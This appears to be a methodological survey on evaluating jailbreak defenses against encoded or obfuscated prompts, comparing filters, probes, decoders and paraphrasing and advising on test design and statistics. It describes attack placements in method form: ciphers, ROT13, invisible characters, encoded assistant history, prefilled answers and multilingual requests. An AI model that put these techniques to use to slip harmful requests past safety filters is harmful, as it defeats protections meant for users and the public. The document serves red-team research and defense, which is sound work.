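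The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the guarded model's internal activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Participants made about 198,000 jailbreak attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that worked on all eight questions.

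One vulnerability is too few to establish that this system is stronger than the original exchange classifier. At that classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. Combining the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence that reading whole exchanges helps. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries in total, and chance alone would produce a difference this large in their favor about 4.5% of the time. But the questions, rewards, classifiers and guarded models also changed between the tests.

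The footnote about experts concerns the two-stage system, so it neither shows that the production system has the same weakness nor rules it out.

A probe might catch coded text that a separate classifier can't. If the guarded model can decode a cipher, its activations may contain the meaning even when another model can't read the text. Cunningham and colleagues don't report separate results for ciphers, but on about 7,000 earlier red-team exchanges, the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and the two together did better than either alone.

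### Reading more of the conversation can make a filter worse

An older experiment shows that a filter doesn't always work better when given more text. Gibbs and colleagues ran their word-substitution prompts from 2024 through two input filters, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit and a simpler judge of their own. Each filter used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to classify the prompts. An attack counted as blocked if the filter flagged any of its messages.

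| Filter | Multi-turn attacks missed, reading single messages | Multi-turn attacks missed, reading the conversation | Single-message attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo with GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% | 50.0% | 0% |
| NeMo with GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 51.8% | 96.1% |
| Judge with GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 27.2% | 6.4% |
| Judge with GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 14.1% | 2.1% |

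With GPT-3.5, both filters missed more attacks when they could read the conversation. With GPT-4, NeMo missed no multi-turn attacks but also flagged 96.1% of harmless inputs, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it recognized harm. It was instructed to block garbled language, and a request with random words swapped in looks garbled whether or not it is harmful.

The rule for counting blocks probably contributed too. One conversation had 12 user messages, and a filter that wrongly flagged each message 24% of the time, independently, would flag 96% of harmless conversations of that length. When the same attacks came as a single message, NeMo with GPT-4 had only one chance to flag them and missed 51.8%. A tester who compared only the attack results could mistake the effect of these extra chances for a better understanding of conversations.

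The GPT-4 judge did much better, flagging only 2.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. It still flagged 35.7% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

Neither filter read the model's final answer, so asking for an answer in a Caesar cipher could affect these results only through the extra instruction in the prompt. The experiment can't show how an output filter would have performed.

More recently, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, that the best amount of context varies. They tested a detector that uses a model's gradients, which measure how the model's parameters would have to change to make it more likely to comply. They ran it on 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks and 2,000 real conversations, and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly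 chosen harmless conversation. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each user turn separately and keeping the highest score gave 0.81, while scoring all the user turns together gave 0.74. On Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the turns together gave the higher result, 0.59 compared with 0.56 for separate turns. The researchers suggest that harmless turns dilute the signal on Llama, but this doesn't explain the Qwen results.

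The detector ignores the assistant's replies. If a tester supplies a fixed conversation, the detector therefore gives the same score whether the tester encodes only the user turns or the replies as well, even if the target model responds very differently to the two versions. Because the detector keeps the highest score from any turn, a test that encodes only the last message may count harm found in an earlier plaintext message as a successful detection of the encoded one.

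### Can the filter read the text, or does it fail to act?

A coded request can get past a filter because the filter fails to decode it, in which case the filter needs a decoder or a more capable model. The filter can also decode the harmful meaning and still label the request safe, in which case it needs better training on what to block.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to separate these failures in two open input filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe on each filter's activations to tell harmful plaintext requests from harmless ones, then applied it, without further training, to the same kinds of request in 19 disguises. Combining the probe's result with the filter's decision gives four outcomes.

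| | Filter labels the request unsafe | Filter labels the request safe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects the harmful meaning | Reads it and acts | Reads it but doesn't act |
| Probe doesn't detect the harmful meaning | Reacts to something else, such as the format | Can't read it |

The filters' clearest failures to act came from requests with invisible characters between the letters. For about 8 of 100 harmful requests on Llama Guard and 7 of 100 on WildGuard, the probe could detect the harmful meaning but the filter let the request through. These rates are low partly because both filters often block requests disguised this way. With look-alike letters, the rates were about 3 and 4 per 100, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

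On genuine ciphers, neither filter blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests. The probe didn't work well enough on ciphers to tell whether the filters could read these requests, so Zhang and colleagues call these cases unmeasured. Even where the probe does detect the meaning, this shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the filter could have used it to reach its decision.

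An ordinary significance test suggested that the probe worked on 17 of the 19 disguises for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. After checks for request length and for the probe recognizing particular requests from training, only three remained for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard. In one discarded result, Llama Guard appeared to recognize 77% of harmful requests in a Caesar cipher while blocking none. But Llama Guard's base model couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe was almost certainly responding to something other than meaning.

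Another check put the template around plaintext requests. With the template for one disguise, WildGuard flagged 44 of 100 harmless plaintext requests but only 25 of 100 disguised harmful requests. It flagged 45 of the harmless requests without the template, so it was already flagging far too many. Without a test on harmless requests, the 25% block rate on the attack would have looked like partial protection.

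The researchers found little sign that either filter blocks text simply because it looks encoded. This conclusion is less secure than the others because it relies on a version of the probe that had already been given the same requests in plaintext. A stricter version, with a different threshold, classified between 7 and 26 of 100 requests as blocked simply because they looked encoded.

The distinction also matters for tests of complete systems. Xin and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that at least one filter catches nearly every jailbreak they evaluated. A filter can detect attacks by their meaning or by their form, and one that relies on form may fail when the tester changes the transform or its placement.

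### Defenses that decode the request

Some defenses try to remove the disguise before a filter checks the text. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a decoder in front of Llama Guard. The decoder first tries to decode the user's prompt as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the prompt is in Zulu and, if so, translates it into English. Otherwise, it tries Caesar shifts until a language detector identifies the result as English. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard on examples of the attacks.

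| Transform | Blocked by Llama Guard | Blocked by DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

These gains come partly from fine-tuning. Across all ten attacks, adding the decoder to the original Llama Guard raised the share blocked from 57.65% to 76.23%. Fine-tuning alone raised it to about 92%, and adding the decoder after that gained only another 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's slightly inconsistent figures is correct.

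The fine-tuned filter must therefore have blocked many disguised prompts without first decoding them. Only three of the ten attacks used an encoding, a cipher or translation. Even if the filter had blocked every prompt from the other seven, it would have needed to block at least 72% of the disguised prompts to reach its average. It may have learned to read them, or it may have learned that text in these forms is always harmful, since the fine-tuning examples were all attacks labeled unsafe. The 2,000 harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions with none of the attacks applied, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

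Yang and colleagues' decoder works on the user's prompt, so it does nothing for an encoded answer. It also suits messages that are disguised in full. A request like "How do I onxr them?" is already mostly English, so the language detector may accept it unshifted, leaving "onxr" encoded. A test that transforms whole messages would miss this limitation, and one that transforms only the answer would make the decoder look useless.

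Decoding every prompt added only about 38 milliseconds to the 333 that the fine-tuned filter needed, mostly for trying the Caesar shifts. But each new family of ciphers would need its own decoder.

A filter can also detect a cipher without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (2025) measures the average number of characters per token, which is lower for enciphered text because tokenizers split unfamiliar strings into short pieces. With thresholds of about 2.7 to 2.9 characters per token, the method distinguished Caesar ciphers from ordinary text with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of at least 0.994 on four models' tokenizers.

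Because the filter averages characters per token over the whole message, its success depends on how much of the message the tester transforms. Suppose ordinary text has 4 characters per token and enciphered text has 1.5. A fully enciphered message would fall well below the threshold. If only 40 characters of a 440-character message were in cipher, the average would be about 3.5, and the filter would treat the message as normal. The filter would also flag a harmless enciphered question as readily as a harmful one, because it detects only the cipher.

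### Defenses that normalize the answer

An output filter can decode or clean up an answer before checking it. The benefit is easiest to measure when the filter is looking for known text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter searching for known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. It attributes this partly to the filter's fixed list of things to find. But a search for exact text misses a secret if the model writes it in any other form.

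Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested this by giving a made-up secret to an AI agent running on GPT-4o, then having the agent read web pages designed to make it send the secret elsewhere. The test was about data leaks, not jailbreaks, but the filter had the same problem as one that checks coded answers.

| Form of the secret | No filter | Exact-match filter | Normalizing filter |
|---|---|---|---|
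| Plaintext and five forms the filter could reverse | 56.7% leaked | 50.0% leaked | 0% leaked |
| Three forms the filter could not reverse | 33.3% leaked | 33.3% leaked | 33.3% leaked |

The exact-match filter stopped only the plaintext leaks. The normalizing filter, which reversed five common disguises before searching, stopped every leak it was designed to catch. Rahman and Kim point out that this perfect result only confirms that the filter could undo the disguises it was written to undo. It had no effect on the other three forms. One of those leaked every time, and the other two never leaked, even without a filter.

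A tester should therefore keep some transforms out of the defense's development and use them only in the final test. The model's answer must also be transformed in that test. If the tester transforms only the request and the model answers in English, there is nothing to normalize, so the exact-match and normalizing filters will get the same score.

Normalizing is harder in a jailbreak test because a harmful answer can take many forms, so there is no single string to search for. Rahman and Kim prefer to restrict where the agent can send data, which works regardless of the encoding. That doesn't help against jailbreaks, because the harmful answer goes to the user who asked for it.

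### Paraphrase and back-translation

A paraphrasing defense rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the target model, to try to remove any disguise while keeping the meaning. Its effect on a coded prompt depends on the model doing the rewriting. If that model decodes the prompt into English, the target may detect the harm and refuse. If it copies the code unchanged, the defense does nothing. If it garbles the code, the target can't decode the request, so the attack fails even though neither model detected the harm. Garbling would also ruin harmless coded requests.

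The scoring method can also change how strong this kind of defense appears. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the paraphrasing defense SemanticSmooth removed 35% of the successful code-task attacks on Llama-3.1-8B when GPT-5-mini did the labeling, but only 21% when WildGuard did.

A defense that paraphrases only the latest message can't remove obfuscation from earlier ones. In a conversation about apples, the latest message may be "How do I bake them?", which contains nothing to decode. A test that obfuscated only the latest message would therefore measure this defense under the most favorable conditions. Paraphrasing the whole history would also cover the earlier messages, but each additional paraphrase could change the meaning.

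One of the two defenses called back-translation translates the prompt into another language and back, which removes unusual wording much as paraphrasing does. Translating doesn't require decoding a cipher, so the program may copy enciphered text or corrupt it. The defense can also undo a tester's translation. If the test sends a request in Swahili and the defense returns it in English, the test no longer measures how the target handles Swahili.

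In the other version, a model reads the target's first answer and guesses which request would have produced it. The defense then sends this guess to the target and blocks the original answer if the target refuses. A transform on the request makes no direct difference, because the model making the guess never reads the request. It can guess the question from a plain answer about baking apples even if the question was in ROT13, but it may fail if the answer is in ROT13 and it can't decode it. A request-only test would therefore favor this defense for the same reason it favors an output filter.

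### Defenses across languages

A defense can reduce unsafe answers in one language and increase them in another. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* tested a prompt that tells the target model to check its own answer for harm. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests before and after adding this prompt. The second figure in each pair is calculated from the reported percentage change. The jailbreak is a template with rules against refusing.

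| Model and request | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain request | 11.5% → 27.5% | 44.5% → 36.0% | 17.0% → 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, plain request | 13.5% → 6.5% | 38.0% → 29.5% | 33.0% → 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, jailbreak | 47.5% → 84.5% | 87.5% → 84.0% | 85.5% → 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, jailbreak | 15.0% → 0.5% | 82.0% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 3.5% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the self-check defense more than doubled unsafe answers in English but nearly eliminated them in Swahili. On GPT-4o, it worked well in all three languages, though a quarter of the Bengali answers remained unsafe. A tester who used only English would have rejected the defense for Qwen and overestimated its strength on GPT-4o.

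Some of the improvement may not be real. The unsafe rate leaves out invalid answers, so a defense that confuses the model can appear to make it safer. Also, no native speaker checked the judge's labels in Swahili, where some of the largest improvements occurred.

Relative changes can also exaggerate small effects. On another set of 520 requests, the study reports that the self-check made Qwen2.5-7B's English results 1,500% worse. The unsafe rate started at 0.58%, so it rose to about 9%, which is still a serious failure but a much smaller one than the percentage change suggests.

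The same study trained small classifiers to detect unsafe answers, with only Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain requests as training data. The best versions worked fairly well on all six models' answers to jailbreaks, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.89 for the two kinds of attack. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best F1 score was 0.68, and only 55% of the answers the classifier flagged were unsafe.

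The researchers also tried giving the classifier extra information, such as the answer's sentiment or emotion. The user's question was the only addition that significantly improved the results with all three methods of representing the text. This result supports the case for exchange classifiers using a different kind of transform. However, the classifiers learned to flag invalid answers as well as harmful ones, so some of the improvement could come from recognizing answers that don't fit the question.

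## Which versions should a test include, and how can they be compared?

A test should include the placements its attacker could use, plus a few that help explain the results. Someone typing into a chat window can encode their own messages but can't rewrite the model's replies. A success rate measured on a fully encoded history may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from chat users.

### What each attacker can write

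The table covers three kinds of attacker. An API customer is a developer who calls the model from their own program. The last column is for an attacker who controls only a document the model retrieves, such as a web page.

| Text | Chat user | API customer | Controls only a retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | No | Yes | No |
| User turns | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier assistant replies | Only by getting the model to write them | Yes | No |
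| Opening words of the new answer | No | On some models | No |
| Instruction to answer in code | Yes | Yes | Only inside the document |

A chat user can still get encoded assistant replies by asking the model to answer in ROT13 from the start. This works only if the model agrees and can write ROT13.

An attacker who controls only a document can't use any of the placements discussed so far, because they all change the conversation's messages. To model this attacker, a tester would leave the conversation in plaintext and compare a plain document with an encoded one. This is usually a test of prompt injection, since the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

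### What providers allow

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all let API customers supply earlier assistant messages. OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives an example in which the caller writes both sides of a knock-knock joke, including the assistant's "Who's there?" Google calls the assistant's role "model", and its *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes using that role to insert the model's messages into a conversation. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* now recommends keeping the history on Google's servers, but a tester who wants to encode the assistant's replies should send the history themselves.

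Newer Claude models restrict changes to earlier parts of a conversation. They return their reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the caller normally sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says a request fails if the caller has changed the system message, the tools or an earlier message and sends back thinking blocks from later in the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this is meant to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

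A test that encodes Claude's live replies before sending them back would trigger this error. The tester can remove the thinking blocks, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning. If only the plaintext version keeps its blocks, the comparison mixes the effects of the encoding and the lost reasoning. Removing the blocks from every version avoids this. A history that the tester wrote from scratch has no thinking blocks.

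Fewer providers let the caller start the model's new answer. Anthropic allows it only on Claude 4.5 and earlier, and has already retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. Google ended support with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Those two and all later Google models return an error if the last message in a request comes from the model. OpenAI's guide to conversations describes no way to do it. In *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a forum thread from the GPT-4o period, users reported that the model began a new answer instead of continuing the one they had started.

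Some other models still allow prefilling. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, part of the documentation for a library that connects programs to many providers, lists DeepSeek and Mistral as supporting it. Llama.cpp, a popular program for people who run open models themselves, has also supported it since a change by matteoserva (2025), described in *Prefilling assistant message in openai compatible API*. A tester comparing commercial and open models should therefore leave prefilling out of the shared versions and report it separately for the models that allow it.

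### Realistic and diagnostic versions

A version is realistic if the attacker being modeled could produce it, and diagnostic if its only purpose is to help explain a result. The same version can be either, depending on the attacker. For example, an encoded history with replies written by the tester is realistic for an API customer but diagnostic for a chat user.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests when only the user turns are encoded and 30% when the assistant's replies are too. The 30% is a fair estimate of what an API customer could achieve with that method. For a chat product, the tester should report the 5% as the measured risk and treat the 30% as a warning. The tester should then run a live test in which the user asks for coded replies from the first message, because that might let a chat user reach the same 30%.

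Diagnostic versions are most useful when they differ from a realistic version in only one respect. For example, the template-only version tells the model that a plaintext message might be in code. An attacker would gain nothing from this, but it shows whether the instructions alone cause refusals.

### Six versions, one change at a time

The six versions below use the same requests and the same conversation history. Each one makes a single change to the version above it.

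| Version | Change from the row above | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | None | Chat user |
| Template only | Add the instructions | Chat user |
| Current user turn | Encode the latest user message | Chat user |
| All user turns | Encode the earlier user messages | Chat user |
| Whole history | Encode the assistant's earlier replies | API customer, or a chat user if the model replied in code |
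| Whole history and answer | Ask for the answer in code | API customer, or a chat user if the model replied in code |

"Whole history" here includes the current user turn. The access column describes which messages are encoded, assuming the model wrote the replies. If the tester wrote them, a chat user couldn't reproduce any of these conversations exactly.

With 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, each version needs 400 answers, so six versions need 2,400 for each transform and model. A single-message test has no earlier turns, so it needs only four versions and 1,600 answers.

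The versions are comparable only if the template stays the same. With ROT13, it could be "Some messages may be in ROT13. Answer in English." This is true even when every message is in plaintext, unlike a notice that the text is encoded. In the last version, only the final word changes, from "English" to "ROT13". The instruction about the answer is meant to stop the model from copying the form of its earlier replies. The template should also stay in the same position, preferably in a user message, since a chat user can't write the system message.

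Some settings can also create differences between versions. Anthropic counts thinking toward the limit on an answer's length, so Claude Fable 5.2 can run out of tokens before it writes any text. This may happen more often in some versions than others, because a coded conversation may need more thinking and a longer answer. A generous limit helps, and empty answers should have their own category. Anthropic also offers an option that sends declined requests to a different model. A tester who turned it on could score answers from Claude Opus 5 as answers from Fable 5.2.

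### All 16 combinations

Changing one thing at a time measures each effect in only one setting. The six versions test a request for a coded answer only in a conversation that is already in code, so they don't show its effect in a plaintext conversation. The two effects can differ. In *Multilingual Blending*, asking GPT-4o for a mixed-language answer had an effect only when the request was mixed too.

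A full design tests all 16 combinations of encoding or leaving plain each of four parts (the current user turn, the earlier user turns, the earlier assistant turns and the answer). With 400 requests, that makes 6,400 answers per transform and model, about 2.7 times as many as the six versions. If all 16 include the template, a plaintext version without it adds another 400 answers.

For each of the four parts, the full design has eight pairs of versions that differ only in whether that part is encoded. Averaging over the pairs estimates the part's effect more precisely than a single pair would, and comparing them shows whether the effect depends on which other parts are encoded. Zhou and colleagues found one such dependence in their nine-way translation experiment. On DeepSeek, translating a second part of the request into Spanish lowered the refusal rate by 4.7 points less than translating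 the first. Of the eight such differences they tested, only this one remained significant after correction.

The tester could instead use the extra answers to cover more requests. With about the same 6,400 answers, the six versions could cover 533 harmful and 533 harmless requests, which is usually better if the tester expects small effects. The tester could also check just the most likely dependence by adding a seventh version, with a plaintext conversation and a coded answer, for a total of only 2,800 answers.

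### Comparing the same requests

Every version should use the same requests, so that the tester can compare how the model responds to each request across versions. Models easily refuse some requests in any form and almost always answer others. If each version had its own set of requests, those differences would add noise to the comparison.

In a paired test, only the requests whose result changes between versions count as evidence of a difference. In the translation experiment by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini's refusals changed one way for 12 of the 188 requests and the other way for two. The difference is 10/188, or 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. If both refusal rates were around 90% and the tester treated the two versions as separate groups, the standard error would be about 3.1 points. Reducing it to 2.0 would take about two and a half times as many requests.

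Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the model's answers. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by setting to zero the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. That isn't possible on some newer models. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model ignores custom temperatures, and Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out for Claude Fable 5.2. A tester can measure the remaining randomness by running the plaintext version twice and counting how many results change.

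### How many requests?

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if it's real. For a paired test, a standard approximation gives the number of requests needed:

requests needed = (a × √s + b × √(s − d²))² ÷ d²

In this formula, s is the share of requests that change in either direction, and d is the share that change one way minus the share that change the other. For a single test at the 5% level, a is 1.96, and for 80% power, b is 0.84.

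In the Gemini example, s is 14 ÷ 188 = 0.0745 and d is 10 ÷ 188 = 0.0532. The formula gives (0.535 + 0.225)² ÷ 0.00283, or about 205 requests.

A tester who makes six comparisons needs a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by six, which gives 0.83% and raises a to 2.64. The requirement is then (0.720 + 0.225)² ÷ 0.00283, or about 316 requests. The Holm correction that Zhou and colleagues used is never stricter than Bonferroni, so 316 is a safe number to plan with.

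These figures are for harmful requests only. The table shows how much they depend on the pattern of changes. The middle two rows are invented variations on the first, and the last row is Mistral's result for Spanish in the same experiment.

| Requests changing each way | Difference, in points | Needed for one test | Needed for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 2, out of 188 | 5.3 | 205 | 316 |
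| 10 and 4, out of 188 | 3.2 | 572 | 883 |
| 17 and 7, out of 188 | 5.3 | 352 | 544 |
| 28 and 2, out of 190 | 13.7 | 64 | 100 |

In the second row, two of the 12 requests switch direction, and the test needs nearly three times as many requests. This is a good reason not to plan around the exact effect found in an earlier study, especially if the study was small and its effect stood out. The third row adds five random changes in each direction. The difference stays at 5.3 points, but the extra noise raises the number of requests needed by about 70%.

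With 200 harmful requests, the design with six versions has about 79% power to detect the Gemini effect in one planned test, but only about 55% after a six-test correction. It would easily detect an effect as large as Mistral's. The formula slightly overestimates power for the exact test that Zhou and colleagues used, since 205 requests give about 78% power by exact calculation instead of 80%.

Detecting a change in the harm gap takes more requests, because refusals of both harmful and harmless requests can vary. If the two vary by similar amounts, detecting a 5.3-point change takes roughly 400 requests of each kind, even for a single test.

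### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test sends every request in every version and reports a success rate for each version, which makes it better for finding out which placement matters. An adaptive test uses earlier results to decide what to try next, as a real attacker would. It is better for estimating what a persistent attacker could achieve, but its success rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

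Suppose each of five placements gets a harmful answer to 10% of requests. If the tester counts a request as successful when any placement works, the combined rate could be anywhere from 10%, if the same requests succeed with every placement, to 50%, if each placement succeeds on different requests. It would be 41% if the successes were independent. Any increase above 10% comes from combining the placements, since the model is no more vulnerable to any single one.

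Repeating a plaintext request can also raise its success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in plaintext. By their stricter judge's standard, none succeeded with one answer per request, and 50% succeeded with 100. An informal manual review put the second figure at about 42%. If a tester tries five placements and keeps the best result, the fair baseline is therefore the plaintext request sent five times. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting both this baseline and the result of a single attempt.

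Changing the number of attempts can even reverse which of two attacks ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that puts the request in a fictional story with one that repeatedly rewrites it. On the model Vicuna-7B, the story attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers. When both had up to five answers, the story attack reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal. Even with equal numbers of answers, rewriting used more computation because it needed extra model calls to revise and check its prompts.

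Choosing the best placement overall causes a smaller bias than choosing the best one for each request. If five placements all have a true success rate of 20% and the tester measures each on a different set of 200 requests, the highest of the five results will average about 23%. Using the same requests for all five usually makes the bias smaller, because their errors tend to be correlated. A tester can remove the bias by choosing the placement on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

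A search that stops as soon as a judge reports success may find answers that the judge scores as successes but that aren't useful to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues advise using a different judge for the final score where possible. They also recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which would show whether a high success rate comes from an effective placement or from many tries.

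### What to report

Nguyen and colleagues give a long list of records that other researchers would need to repeat a jailbreak test. For a comparison of placements, a report should state at least:

- the attacker it models, and which versions that attacker could send
- the exact text the target received in each version, including the template, and who wrote the assistant's earlier replies
- the model version, the date, the sampling settings, the length limit and whether the history included thinking blocks
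- the attack success, refusal and comprehension rates for harmful requests in each version, and the refusal and comprehension rates for the matched harmless ones
- how many requests changed each way in each comparison, which comparisons the tester planned in advance, and the correction for multiple tests
- the number of attempts per request, the number of separate searches, the stopping rule and any calls to other models
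- the judge, the text it received, and its error rates against human labels in each version
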